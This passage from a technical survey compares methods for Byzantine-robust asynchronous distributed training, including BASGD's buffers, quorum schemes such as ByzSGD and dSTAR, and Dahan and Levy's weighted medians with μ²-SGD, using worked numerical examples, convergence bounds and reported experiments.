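The run lasted 20,000 rounds. In each round the validator scored five participants and combined the updates of the 15 with the best overall scores. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the model scored 51.0%, the same as a model trained conventionally for the same number of steps. The two models were within half a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The first model may have been trained on more text, because participants could process as much data as they liked. It was trained on an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens (word fragments), compared with 120 billion for the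 conventional model.

Gauntlet is synchronous and ignores late updates. An earlier version let the participants' models drift apart, but Lidin and colleagues found it hard to distinguish bad updates from the effects of differences between a participant's model and the validator's. In a simulation, a participant whose model was three rounds behind soon received a lower rating than one that was up to date. An asynchronous server that scored updates this way would risk penalising slow honest workers.

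A harmful update can also enter the average before the validator has scored its sender. Gauntlet limits the damage by scaling all updates to the same length and using only the sign of each coordinate of the combined update. Lidin and colleagues say the scaling greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine participants, but they give no figures.

In the second, much larger run, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026, *Covenant-72B*) trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, again in synchronous rounds. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. On average, 24.4 were active in a round and Gauntlet selected 16.9 of them. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6% on HellaSwag. LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a data centre on 2 trillion tokens, scored 65.6% on MMLU and 84.3% on HellaSwag.

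These runs show that scoring by loss is practical at large scale, but they don't measure how well it resists attacks. The number of rejected updates doesn't measure dishonesty either, because the system keeps extra participants active to replace any that drop out.

Gauntlet also depends on an honest validator. In the Templar run, the validator with the most tokens at stake chose whose updates to use. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed nearly two years of data from the whole network and found that stake strongly predicted participants' earnings, while performance was only weakly rewarded.

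## What is gained and lost by waiting for several updates?

A server that waits for several updates before each step can apply a median or another robust aggregator to them, and it needs no trusted data. Waiting also weakens flooding, because one worker cannot make the server step more often by sending more updates. However, the server takes fewer steps, and training almost stops if too few workers respond in time. *BASGD* (Yang and Li, 2021) introduced the main method of this kind, buffered asynchronous SGD.

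### Buffers

BASGD numbers the workers from 0 to n−1 and gives the server B buffers. Worker s fills buffer s mod B (the remainder after dividing s by B). When a gradient g arrives, the server does three things:

1. It adds g to the average in that worker's buffer. If the buffer already holds N−1 gradients with average h, the new average is ((N−1)·h + g)/N.
2. If every buffer now holds at least one gradient, it applies a robust aggregator to the B averages, takes a step with the result and empties all the buffers.
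3. It sends the newest model back to the worker, whether or not it has just taken a step.

Workers never sit idle, and a fast worker's extra gradients reduce the noise in its buffer. With one buffer and no robust aggregator, the method is plain asynchronous SGD. With one buffer per worker, every step needs a gradient from every worker, as in synchronous training, but the workers may have computed their gradients on different versions of the model.

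### Fifteen workers and five buffers

Suppose there are 15 workers and five buffers, and workers 0 and 6 are Byzantine. Worker 0 sends the server 98 copies of −100, while each of its neighbours sends one honest gradient. Worker 6 sends the value 50 once. The table shows one coordinate of the gradient, whose true value is about 1.

| Buffer | Workers | Average in the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (Byzantine), 5, 10 | −98 |
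| 1 | 1, 6 (Byzantine), 11 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 2, 7, 12 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 13 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4, 9, 14 | 1.2 |

The mean of the five averages is −15.5, but the median is 1.1. The median stays between 0.9 and 1.2 whatever the two Byzantine workers send. The flood moves the average in buffer 0 closer to −100, but that buffer is still only one of five inputs.

A third Byzantine worker in another buffer would give the Byzantine workers control of the median. In general, the median needs B ≥ 2f+1, so five buffers tolerate two Byzantine workers whether there are 15 workers or 1,500. Each Byzantine worker also spoils the honest gradients in its buffer, so although 13% of the workers here are Byzantine, 40% of the buffers are bad.

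With five buffers, each step takes at least five arrivals. If every arrival is equally likely to come from any worker, the average is 5·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 11, because some buffers receive several gradients before the last one receives any. With 15 buffers, the average would be about 50.

Waiting also stops a flood from making honest gradients staler. Suppose each honest worker needs one second per gradient. Buffers 2, 3 and 4 each receive three gradients per second, all from honest workers, so the server can take at most three steps per second, however often workers 0 and 6 report. Honest gradients are then about three steps late. In the earlier flooding example, where the server applied every gradient on arrival, one worker sending 90 updates per second raised the honest delay to 99 steps.

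### When a buffer stays empty

If worker 0 stops responding, workers 5 and 10 still fill the buffer that the three share. If all three are offline, the server waits until the timer described earlier runs out and then reassigns the workers that have responded. This changes only a table on the server, so the server doesn't need to notify the workers.

*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, the 2023 journal version, tested how long the timer should run. The tests used 10 buffers, three Byzantine workers and three stragglers that took 10 times as long as the others. At 0.01 seconds, the server emptied its buffers so often that it hardly ever updated the model. At 100 seconds, it waited too long for empty buffers to fill. Between 0.1 and 10 seconds, training was stable and did better than both Kardam and synchronous SGD with momentum. The paper recommends setting the timer long enough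 that more than B workers can usually report.

Reassigning workers cannot help when fewer than B of them respond, because every step needs gradients from B different workers. If f Byzantine workers stay silent, only n−f workers can fill the buffers, so B can be at most n−f. But the same f workers could send bad gradients instead, and then the median needs B ≥ 2f+1. Both conditions can hold only if n ≥ 3f+1. With 15 workers, the server can therefore tolerate at most four Byzantine ones, and it needs between 9 and 11 buffers to tolerate four. The convergence theorems for BASGD do not include this limit because they are stated in terms of the server's steps, so they do not cover a server that has stopped.

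### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume that the loss is L-smooth, that the true gradient has norm at most D, and that an honest worker's gradient has variance at most σ². Workers may hold different data, as long as each honest worker's average gradient is within κ of the true gradient.

A worker counts as heavily delayed when its delay exceeds a fixed limit τmax. The theorems limit the number r of workers that are either Byzantine or heavily delayed at any step. Smoothness bounds the error of a late gradient by L times the distance the model has moved since the gradient was computed. Without a limit on the delay, that distance has no useful bound, so the proof treats a heavily delayed worker like a Byzantine one, which can send any vector. In the example with five buffers, r can be at most 2, so if two workers are Byzantine and even one honest worker is heavily delayed, the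 theorem no longer applies. A larger τmax reduces the number of heavily delayed workers but makes the bounds worse.

**Median and trimmed mean.** One theorem covers aggregators whose output, in each coordinate, always lies between the (r+1)-th smallest and the (r+1)-th largest input. With a step size proportional to 1/√T, the average squared gradient norm over T steps is at most a term that shrinks as 1/√T plus an error floor of order

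(B−r)·d·D·σ + (B−r)·d·D·κ + ((B−r)·d)^(3/2)·L·D·D̄·τmax

where d is the number of parameters and D̄ is D with an allowance for sampling noise. The parts of the floor come from sampling noise, from differences between the workers' data and from delay. The second is zero if all workers draw from the same distribution.

This floor is too high to be informative for a neural network. The assumption on gradient length already limits the squared gradient norm to D². With three good buffers and the 66,230 parameters of the earlier digit-recognition network, the noise part alone is about 200,000·Dσ. This is below D² only if σ is less than D/200,000, leaving out constant factors.

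The delay part of the bound is avoidable. A step size proportional to 1/√T also shrinks the distance the model moves in τmax steps, but the lemma behind this theorem bounds the error from delay without using the step size.

**Any rule that works synchronously.** A second theorem does use it. It starts from how an aggregator behaves in synchronous training, where its output Ĝ must satisfy

E⟨∇f(x), Ĝ⟩ ≥ ‖∇f(x)‖² − A₁ and E‖Ĝ‖² ≤ A₂²

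The constant A₁ measures how far bad inputs can turn the step away from the true gradient. The aggregator must also be stable, meaning that if its inputs change by lengths e₁, …, e_B, its output changes by at most √(e₁² + … + e_B²). For BASGD with such a rule, the average squared gradient norm is at most of order

√(L/T)·(Δ + A₂² + √(B−r)·τmax·D·A₂) + (B−r)·L^(3/2)·τmax²·A₂²/T^(3/2) + A₁

All the terms with τmax now vanish as T grows, and the bound depends on the dimension only through A₁ and A₂. The aggregator has the same error floor, A₁, in synchronous training, so asynchrony does not raise it in the long run. The journal version also proves that A₁ is below D² if the aggregator's expected error is always smaller than D by some margin, so this bound can be informative where the other is not.

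The median and the trimmed mean are stable, but Krum is not, because when two inputs have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can make it select the other one. The paper nevertheless lists Krum among the rules that satisfy the two inequalities.

### Adding momentum

In BASGDm, each worker sends its momentum, with the parameter β as before, instead of its latest gradient, and the server's part of the algorithm is unchanged. Karimireddy and colleagues had shown that momentum removes the error floor in synchronous training, and the journal version proves that it also does so for asynchronous workers that all draw their data from one distribution.

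Let δ be the share of bad inputs to the aggregator (up to 40% in the example, not 13%) and c the aggregator's constant. Without momentum, the bound never falls below 2(4cδ+1)σ². With 1−β = ηL and the best step size η, its largest term for long runs is

4·√( LΔ·(4cδ+1)·(σ² + 8(4cδ+1)·(τmax+1)²·D²) / T )

The remaining terms shrink as T^(−3/4) or faster, so there is no floor. The best η is proportional to 1/√T, so the number of past gradients in each average, roughly 1/(ηL), has to grow with √T. The experiments kept β at 0.9, which averages over about 10 gradients.

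Even when δ = 0, the bound is weaker than the guarantee for honest asynchronous workers. Its leading term depends on τmax and D, which do not affect the leading term in the honest case. When the delay part dominates, doubling τmax roughly quadruples the number of steps needed. Adding workers does not reduce the σ² part. According to the journal version, a looser bound is reasonable because the error from late gradients helps an attacker, but it is unknown whether the dependence on τmax can be improved.

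### Experiments under four attacks

The main experiments in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 30 workers, each with its own random slowdown. The server used 10 buffers against three Byzantine workers and 15 buffers against six, so the Byzantine workers could corrupt up to 30% or 40% of the buffers, respectively. A second experiment trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in Wikipedia text (the WikiText-2 dataset), with three Byzantine workers and 15 buffers. The paper plots the accuracies as curves but doesn't give the numerical values.

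| Attack | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Random disturbance | BASGD and BASGDm clearly better than Kardam | both better than Kardam |
| Sign flipping (factor 10) | both train well; Kardam fails | both train; Kardam diverges |
| "Fall of Empires" (ε = 6) | BASGDm clearly best | BASGDm better than Kardam; BASGD also better, except with the trimmed mean |
| "A Little Is Enough" | no clear difference with three Byzantine workers; BASGDm clearly best with six | as for "Fall of Empires" |

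Momentum mattered more than the choice between the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping. On text, BASGD with the trimmed mean was slightly worse than Kardam under the last two attacks, possibly because the trimmed mean works less well in high dimensions. Adding momentum removed this weakness.

The "A Little Is Enough" attack was very weak with three Byzantine workers. By the formula given earlier, each Byzantine gradient lies only 0.05 standard deviations from the honest mean in each coordinate. With six Byzantine workers, the shift is 0.21 standard deviations.

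The attacks in these experiments apparently did not include flooding. In the Kardam runs for which the paper counts gradients, three of the 30 workers were Byzantine, and they sent exactly 10% of all gradients. The experiments therefore test the aggregators and momentum but provide little evidence about how well buffers protect against floods, which is the main reason for having them.

### The cost when nobody attacks

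Without Byzantine workers, plain asynchronous SGD was the most accurate method. BASGD was slightly less accurate, and the gap grew as the number of buffers rose from 5 to 30. Much of the gap is probably due to BASGD taking fewer steps. In 160 passes through the data, the workers send about 320,000 gradients. Plain asynchronous SGD takes a step for each of them, while BASGD takes at most 32,000 steps with 10 buffers and about 10,700 with 30. All methods started with the same step size.

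The server's computation adds little time. The 160 passes took 1,172 seconds with plain asynchronous SGD and 1,191 seconds with BASGDm and the trimmed mean, less than 2% more. With the geometric median or centred clipping, BASGDm took about 1,288 seconds, 10% more than plain asynchronous SGD. These are the times to process a fixed number of gradients, not to reach a given accuracy.

### Waiting for a quorum

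The server can also send every worker the same model and wait for the first q replies, a quorum, instead of sorting workers into buffers. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) uses quorums in ByzSGD, which replaces the single trusted server with several servers, some of which may be Byzantine. Each server must wait for at least 2f+1 gradients so that most come from honest workers, but it cannot safely wait for more than n−f because f workers may never answer. ByzSGD therefore needs n ≥ 3f+1 workers. The number of buffers in BASGD has the same range, from 2f+1 to n−f.

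In ByzSGD, each worker collects models from several servers, and tolerating f′ Byzantine servers requires at least 3f′+2 servers. The honest servers receive different sets of gradients, so their models drift apart. To bring the models closer again, the servers periodically exchange them and each takes a median.

The usual way to replicate a server is to make all copies agree on the order of every update. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider this impractical when each update can be hundreds of megabytes. They argue that training is easier than consensus because the copies need not be identical, as long as they all end up with good models. This argument is hard to reconcile with the sketch by Damaskinos and colleagues, in which a resilient training method would solve consensus.

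ByzSGD makes no assumption about the speed of workers or messages. It uses only gradients computed on the current step's model, so they are never stale, but the work of any worker slower than the quorum is lost. If 15 workers each need one second per gradient, a quorum method such as ByzSGD can take at most one step per second, compared with three for BASGD with five buffers.

The convergence proof requires the true gradient to have length at least 9(n−f)·σ′ plus a term that depends on the smoothness of the loss, where σ′ bounds the distance between a sampled gradient and the true one. For 15 workers and f = 4, the first part is 99σ′. Near a stationary point, where the true gradient is small, this condition can hold only if the samples are very large.

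In tests against ordinary TensorFlow, a widely used training library, ByzSGD had an overhead of about 32% in convergence and 28% to 220% in throughput. A synchronous variant had a lower throughput overhead, 24% to 176%, because its workers can filter out bad models without contacting every server.

Catalyst, the method in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, can use slow workers' updates instead of discarding them. The server waits for the first 2f+1 updates of the newest model, groups them by direction and averages the largest group after shortening long updates. When a late update arrives, the server repeats the grouping with that update included and, if it passes this check, uses it in the next step. Under attack, Catalyst reached up to 1.75 times the accuracy of earlier asynchronous methods. It needs at least 3f+1 workers, rather than the 2f+1 stated in the paper, because with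 fewer, f silent workers could prevent the server from ever collecting 2f+1 updates.

### A smaller quorum with trusted data

*dSTAR* (Yan, Chaudhari and Kleinrock, 2024) lets the server continue after k acceptable gradients, where k can be smaller than 2f+1. In the first round, the server waits for all workers and takes the median of their gradients. It computes a gradient v on its own validation data and records how far the median is from v and how well the two align. In later rounds, it accepts a gradient only if it does at least as well as that median on both measures, relative to the length of the current v. The server takes a step once it has k such gradients or all workers have replied.

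The method needs only n > 2f. In the tests, 35% of the 25 workers were Byzantine, and they replied much sooner than the honest ones. The server waited for eight gradients, so all eight could come from Byzantine workers. The protection therefore comes from the validation data, as in Zeno++ and AFLGuard, and not from an honest majority in the quorum.

The accuracies on Fashion-MNIST show how much the synchronous rules varied from one attack to another. CGE averages the shortest gradients.

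| Rule | "A Little Is Enough" | "Fall of Empires" | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSTAR | 88.8% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| CGE | 88.3% | 82.4% | 89.5% |
| Krum | 88.2% | 40.8% | 88.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 16.6% | 32.5% | 89.4% |

On CIFAR-10, dSTAR reached 91% to 92% with or without an attack. Plain averaging without Byzantine workers reached 94.3%, so the method costs about three percentage points. CGE did slightly better than dSTAR under one of the two attacks, with 93.5%, but under the other no synchronous rule exceeded 47%. (The paper's text and table disagree about which attack was which.)

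A step took 3.8 seconds on average, against 7.6 seconds for the synchronous rules, which waited for all 25 workers. The theory has a milder form of the weakness in ByzSGD's theory. With these numbers, the true gradient must be at least about twice as long as the standard deviation of an honest gradient. Yan and colleagues describe the setting as synchronous because dSTAR drops every gradient that misses its round.

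### Is BASGD really asynchronous?

Otsuka and colleagues call BASGD "nearly synchronous" and argue that it may therefore give smaller speedups than asynchronous SGD. The journal version of the BASGD paper partly agrees, calling BASGD fully asynchronous for the workers but "semi-asynchronous" for the server. It replies that a server without data has to limit how often it updates the model.

How close BASGD comes to synchronous training depends on the number of buffers and the number of fast workers. In the earlier example, nine workers need one second per gradient and one needs 100. In 100 seconds, a synchronous server takes one step and a plain asynchronous server takes 901. BASGD takes between 100 and 300 steps with three buffers, enough to tolerate one Byzantine worker, and about 100 with seven buffers, enough to tolerate three. But if four of the ten workers are slow, the six fast ones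 cannot fill seven buffers. Every step needs a gradient from a slow worker, so the server takes at most four steps in 100 seconds.

The charge is therefore fair when the server must tolerate many Byzantine workers and many honest ones are slow, but not when a few buffers are enough. The objection to assuming a limit on delays is weaker against BASGD than against a server that steps on every arrival, because the buffers without Byzantine workers determine how often BASGD's server steps.

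Waiting can be efficient, even when every worker is honest. Ringleader, the method for workers with different data, also stores gradients until it has at least one from every worker. As Maranjyan describes it, the server then applies exactly n updates per round, and the workers keep computing throughout. BASGD takes only one step each time its buffers fill, so part of its slowdown comes from how it uses the stored gradients rather than from waiting.

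The impossibility theorem of Damaskinos and colleagues only partly supports the reply in the journal version, because a server can also limit a fast worker's influence without waiting, as it does in the method of Otsuka and colleagues.

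## Should a robust rule count workers or updates?

A server that stores each worker's latest vector can apply a robust aggregator whenever a new vector arrives, without waiting for the other workers. An ordinary median of the stored vectors weights all workers equally. Dahan and Levy argue that when workers differ in speed, each worker's weight should be proportional to the number of updates it has sent. Combined with a special form of momentum, this weighting gives a convergence guarantee without an error floor, but only while Byzantine workers have sent less than half of all updates.

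### One vote per update

In synchronous training every worker sends one update per round, so the share of Byzantine workers, δ, equals the share of Byzantine updates, λ. In asynchronous training the two can differ greatly. In the earlier example with nine fast workers and one slow one, the slow worker has 10% of the votes in an ordinary median but sends only about 0.1% of the updates.

Giving every worker equal weight also wastes information when all workers are honest. Suppose each worker's vector is the average of all the gradients it has computed, each with variance σ². After 100 seconds, each of the nine fast workers has computed 100 gradients, so its vector has variance σ²/100. The slow worker has computed one, so its vector has variance σ². A plain mean of the ten vectors has variance 0.011σ². A mean weighted by the number of gradients has variance σ²/901, about a tenth of that.

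Dahan and Levy therefore extend the definition of a robust aggregator. Worker i has a vector x_i and a weight s_i, the number of updates it has sent. Honest workers hold at least a share 1−λ of the total weight, with λ < 1/2. Let x̄ be the weighted mean of the honest vectors, and let ρ² be the weighted mean of their expected squared distances from x̄. A rule is a weighted robust aggregator, with constant c, if its output x̂ always satisfies

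E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ c·ρ²

This c includes the factor for the Byzantine share, which was separate in the earlier definition, so a good rule has a c of order λ. The definition also suits synchronous workers that compute gradients on samples of different sizes.

### Weighted medians

To find a weighted median, the server sorts the values and adds up their weights, starting from the smallest value. The median is the value at which the running total first exceeds half of the total weight. If the running total is exactly half at some value, the median is the midpoint between that value and the next.

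Suppose three honest workers hold the values 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and have sent 10, 40 and 11 updates, while a Byzantine worker holds −5 and has sent 39. If we weight each value by its worker's number of updates, the total weight is 100. The cumulative weight is 39 at −5, 49 at 0.8 and 89 at 1.0, so the weighted median is 1.0.

| Byzantine updates | Share λ | Weighted median | Ordinary median |
|---|---|---|---|
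| 39 | 39% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 45% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 70 | 53% | −5 | 0.9 |

The ordinary median ignores the counts, so the attacker gains nothing from the extra updates. But it fails if four Byzantine workers each send −5 five times, because they hold four of the seven votes and the median becomes −5. The weighted median is still 1.0 in that case, because those workers sent only 20 of the 81 updates.

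Weighting workers by their number of updates protects against many slow Byzantine workers, while giving each worker an equal vote protects against a few fast ones. The better choice depends on whether an attacker can more easily obtain extra identities or send extra updates. Registering one machine under many names defeats the ordinary median but does not help against the weighted one, because the names share that machine's total number of updates.

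For vectors, the server can take the weighted median of each coordinate. It can also use the weighted geometric median, the point y that minimises Σ s_i·‖y − x_i‖. A worker with 40 updates then pulls on the result as hard as 40 workers that each sent the same vector once. Dahan and Levy proved that both rules have

c = ((1−λ)/(1−2λ))²

This is 1.3 for λ = 10%, 3.1 for 30% and 9 for 40%. It is at least 1 even when λ is zero, because a median of honest vectors generally differs from their mean.

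### Averaging the vectors near the median

To get a constant of order λ, Dahan and Levy add a trimming step called ω-CTMA, the weighted centred trimmed meta-aggregator. It adapts a rule that Dahan and Levy (2024), in *Fault Tolerant ML*, introduced for synchronous workers. The server

1. computes an anchor with a weighted robust aggregator, such as the weighted median;
2. sorts the vectors by their distance from the anchor;
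3. keeps the nearest ones until their weights add up to a share 1−λ of the total, reducing the weight of the last one so that the sum is exact;
4. returns the weighted mean of what it has kept.

With 39 Byzantine updates and λ = 39%, the anchor is 1.0 and the server keeps a total weight of 61. The Byzantine value, −5, is the farthest from the anchor, so the server drops it and returns 1.003, the weighted mean of the honest values. If the Byzantine worker sends 0.9 instead, its value is closer to the anchor than 0.8 and 1.2 are. The server then keeps 1.0 with weight 40 and 0.9 with weight 21 and returns 0.97, so the attacker affects the average, but only by sending a value close to the honest ones.

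In synchronous tests, the unweighted rule often matched or beat two older rules of the same type. It lost accuracy under strong versions of the attacks "A Little Is Enough" and "Fall of Empires", whose vectors stay close to the honest ones. The rule takes little computation because it needs only the distances to the anchor and a sort. Nearest-neighbour mixing, one of the older rules, compares all pairs of vectors and takes about n times as much computation as a plain average.

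The proved constant of ω-CTMA is 60λ(1+c), where c is the constant of the anchor. It is zero when λ is zero, so aggregation adds no error if no update is Byzantine. But because of the factor of 60, the guarantee is better than the weighted median's only when λ is below about 0.8%. At λ = 10%, the proved constant is 13.6 with trimming and 1.3 for the weighted median alone.

### Double momentum

Weighting a worker by its number of updates is suitable only if its vector becomes more accurate with every update. Ordinary momentum does not have this property. Karimireddy and colleagues' bound on the aggregation error includes a term proportional to 1−β, the weight of the newest gradient, which remains however long training runs. With β = 0.9, the noise in a worker's momentum is almost the same after 30 gradients as after 1,000. A plain average of all past gradients would have less noise, but most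 of those gradients were computed at old models.

The method μ²-SGD, which Dahan and Levy (2023), in *Do Stochastic, Feel Noiseless*, developed for a single machine, solves this by combining two kinds of averaging. The server keeps two models. The robust aggregate moves a model w, and the workers compute their gradients at x, an average of all the w's so far. In the asynchronous version, each update goes through these steps:

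1. A worker receives x and draws a fresh sample. On this one sample it computes two gradients, g_new at x and g_old at the model it received the time before.
2. If this is the worker's s-th update, it changes its vector d to

   d ← (1/s)·g_new + (1 − 1/s)·(d + g_new − g_old)

3. It sends d to the server, which replaces that worker's stored vector and adds one to its count.
4. The server applies the weighted robust aggregator to all n stored vectors and gets d̂.
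5. The server moves w to w − η·t·d̂. If this is outside the set of allowed models, it takes the nearest point inside.
6. The server updates x, the average of all the w's, in which the w from step k has weight k. It sends x to the worker that has just reported.

Before using the old average d, step 2 corrects it by adding g_new − g_old, which estimates how much the gradient has changed between the two models.

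Suppose the loss is x²/2 and each sample adds its own fixed error to the gradient. A worker receives the models 4, 3 and 2, and its samples have errors of +0.6, −0.3 and −0.6, so its gradients are 4.6, 2.7 and 1.4. The second sample's gradient at the old model is 3.7, so the second vector is ½·2.7 + ½·(4.6 + 2.7 − 3.7) = 3.15. The third is 1.9. The true gradient at the last model is 2, so the third vector is off by 0.1, the size of the average of the three errors. A plain average of the three gradients would be 2.9.

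The correction is exact here because a sample's error is the same at every model. In general the error changes as the model moves, so successive models must be close together. Averaging the w's keeps them close. If D is the largest distance between any two allowed models, then x moves by at most 4Dτ/t in the τ steps before step t. After 10,000 steps, x moves by at most 4% of D during a delay of 100 steps. The same delay therefore does less harm as t grows.

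The correction and the averaging of models are both necessary. Without the correction, a worker's noise stays at σ². If the models are not averaged, the distance between successive models and the error of the correction both depend on the step size.

### Why the counts are the right weights

Dahan and Levy proved that after s_i updates, an honest worker's vector d_i satisfies

E‖d_i − ∇f(x_i)‖² ≤ σ̃²/s_i, with σ̃² = 2σ² + 32·D²K²σ_L²

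where x_i is the model that the worker used. The constant σ_L limits how fast a sample's error changes with the model and is zero in the example above. K limits how much a worker's delay varies during training.

In the proof, worker i's error multiplied by its update count s_i is a sum of s_i random terms, one for each update. Each term has mean zero given what came before, and variance at most σ̃². If the server weights each worker by its count, the honest workers' errors combine into one sum with a term for every honest update. After t_h honest updates, their weighted mean therefore has an expected squared error of at most σ̃²/t_h, as if a single worker had computed all the honest gradients. Any other weights would give some updates more influence than others.

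The method needs more resources than plain asynchronous SGD. Each worker computes two gradients per update. The server stores one vector per worker and runs the aggregator on all of them whenever an update arrives. For a model with 72 billion parameters, each vector takes 144 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so 100 workers would need about 14 terabytes on the server.

### The bound on the excess loss

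For a convex loss and a step size of η = 1/(4LT), Dahan and Levy proved that after T updates the excess loss E[f(x(T)) − f(x*)] is at most of order

G*D/T + LD²·τ̄·√(1+c)/T + Dσ̃·√(1+cn)/√T

The first term contains G*, the length of the gradient at the best allowed model. G* is zero unless that model lies on the edge of the allowed set.

The second term comes from delay and depends on τ̄, the age of the oldest model used to compute any of the server's stored vectors, averaged over the run. With nine fast workers and one slow one, τ̄ is about 1,350 steps, because the server keeps using the slow worker's vector until the next one arrives. The 2022 guarantees for honest workers have n, here 10, in a similar place. Much of this gap comes from the proof, which replaces the average age weighted by the counts, about 15 steps in this example, with the largest age. The theorem also includes Byzantine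 workers in τ̄, so one silent worker would make it grow without limit, but the proof needs only the ages for honest workers.

The third term comes from sampling noise and dominates in long runs. Its factor √(1+cn) comes from robust aggregation. A worker with s_i updates has a squared error of about σ̃²/s_i and a weight of s_i, so each honest worker adds about σ̃² to the weighted sum of squared errors, whatever its speed. Dividing this sum by the total number of updates, t, gives an honest spread ρ² of about nσ̃²/t, and the aggregator can add a squared error of c times this spread.

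For the weighted median, c is at least 1 even without Byzantine updates. The factor is then √(1+n), and the server needs n+1 times as many updates, which cancels the whole benefit of having n workers. With ω-CTMA, c is zero when there are no Byzantine updates, so the factor is 1.

When c is proportional to λ, the number of updates the server needs grows with the number of Byzantine workers, f. In the simple case where c = λ and all workers are equally fast, cn = λn = f. The server then needs 11 times as many updates with 10 Byzantine workers out of 100 as it would with none, and 101 times as many with 100 out of 1,000. Using ten times as many workers therefore shortens the training by only about 8%.

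The bound has no error floor because the honest vectors move closer together as training goes on. The noise in each vector shrinks as the worker's count grows, and the differences due to lateness shrink because x moves more and more slowly. The spread of the honest vectors limits an attacker's influence, so that influence also goes to zero. Any fixed c gives a bound that vanishes as T grows, so ω-CTMA is not required.

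### In what sense is the rate optimal?

Dahan and Levy call the rate optimal but do not prove a lower bound for asynchronous Byzantine training. Their claim rests on two comparisons.

Without Byzantine updates, the noise term is Dσ̃/√T. No method can improve on the order 1/√T with T noisy gradients of a convex loss. The second comparison is with synchronous training. If the workers take turns in a fixed order, T updates correspond to R = T/n rounds, and the leading terms become

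LD²/R + Dσ̃·√(1/n + c)/√R

This is the bound that Dahan and Levy had proved for synchronous workers, so asynchrony does not worsen it in this case. They describe the synchronous bound as optimal when c is of order δ, the smallest order that any aggregator can achieve.

For small δ, however, the synchronous guarantee of Alistarh and colleagues is better. It allows an excess loss of order δ/√R from Byzantine workers, compared with √δ/√R here, a tenfold difference when δ is 1%. It also requires that gradient noise never exceed a fixed size, which is a stronger condition than bounded variance.

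The 2023 theorem for BASGDm already gave a bound on the squared gradient norm that vanishes with more updates. Dahan and Levy's claim that no earlier asynchronous method had a vanishing error is therefore true only of bounds on the excess loss. The advantage of their newer bound is that delays enter its leading term only through K.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The analysis assumes a convex loss on a bounded set of models, but neural networks do not have convex losses. The bound on each worker's error does not need convexity, so a worker's vector would also become more accurate in a non-convex problem. That bound does need the set of models to be bounded and the loss to be smooth for every sample, not just on average. Convexity is needed to turn accurate gradients into a small excess loss.

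All honest workers must draw their data from the same distribution. The synchronous theorem allows different data, but its error then has a floor of order √c·Dξ, where ξ measures how much the workers' true gradients differ. If the data differ, weighting by counts would also bias the result toward the data of fast workers.

A worker's longest delay may be at most K times its shortest, and part of σ̃² grows with K², so a single long delay can increase σ̃² sharply. An attacker can cause such a delay with a burst of updates, even while its share of all updates stays below one half. For an honest worker whose delay is normally 10 steps, the earlier burst of 2,000 updates raises K to about 200, which multiplies that part of σ̃² by about 40,000.

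At every step t, Byzantine workers must have sent at most λt of the first t updates, with λ < 1/2. Read literally, this means that the first two updates must be honest. Flooding easily breaks this condition, and ten updates per second were enough in the earlier flooding example. The weighted median then returns the attacker's vector, as it did above with 70 Byzantine updates.

The algorithm does not enforce this limit, and Otsuka and colleagues object to it as they do to a bound on delays. The limit is plausible for accidental faults among similar machines, where a faulty worker is no faster than the others. But it excludes a fault in any machine that is faster than all the others combined, since that machine would send most of the updates.

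### Experiments with unequal speeds

Dahan and Levy trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10, with three runs per setting. They plot the accuracies as curves but don't give numerical values.

| Comparison | Workers (Byzantine) | Byzantine share of updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted and ordinary medians | 17 (8) | 30% or 40% | weighted consistently better |
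| With and without ω-CTMA, CIFAR-10 | 9 (1 or 3) | 10% to 40% | ω-CTMA can improve accuracy |
| μ²-SGD, momentum and plain SGD, CIFAR-10 | 9 (4) | 40% | μ²-SGD equal to momentum, plain SGD generally worse |

They repeated the last two comparisons on MNIST with one very fast Byzantine worker and got similar results.

In the first comparison, a worker's chance of sending the next update was proportional to the square of its index, so the ninth honest worker reported 81 times as often as the first. The attacks were label flipping and sign flipping.

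This set-up favours weighting, because the Byzantine workers had 47% of the votes in an ordinary median but sent at most 40% of the updates. By the formula for c, the constant is 81 when the server counts workers and 9 or less when it counts updates. With one fast Byzantine worker among nine and λ = 40%, the constant is instead about 1.3 for counting workers and 9 for counting updates. Dahan and Levy did not compare weighted and ordinary rules in that situation.

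The experiments also used fixed weights instead of the theorem's, which change with t and s. Every worker gave its newest gradient a weight of 0.25, and x moved a tenth of the way towards w at each step. In *Do Stochastic, Feel Noiseless*, Dahan and Levy explain that the changing weights can be too aggressive for non-convex models. But with a fixed weight, a worker's error no longer falls as 1/s, so the main argument for using the counts does not apply. This may also be why μ²-SGD did no better than ordinary momentum.

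μ²-SGD does have a practical advantage in tuning. Its theoretical step size depends only on L and T, while the theory for ordinary momentum also requires the noise level and the aggregator's constant. On a convex digit-recognition problem with a single machine, it stayed accurate over a wide range of step sizes.

Otsuka and colleagues tested the asynchronous method on handwritten digits. Under the "Fall of Empires" attack, it reached 94.0% accuracy with the weighted geometric median, compared with 96.0% for BASGDm.

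Another experiment compared μ²-SGD with synchronous SGD on a convex least-squares problem with 40 honest workers. The step size of each method was tuned, and weighted averaging replaced robust aggregation. For the same number of computed gradients, μ²-SGD converged more slowly than synchronous SGD. This comparison leaves out the time that asynchronous workers save by not waiting, and μ²-SGD needs two gradients for every update. Even so, the result shows that a convergence rate of optimal order does not guarantee fast training in practice.

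## Can the server limit the influence of workers that report often?

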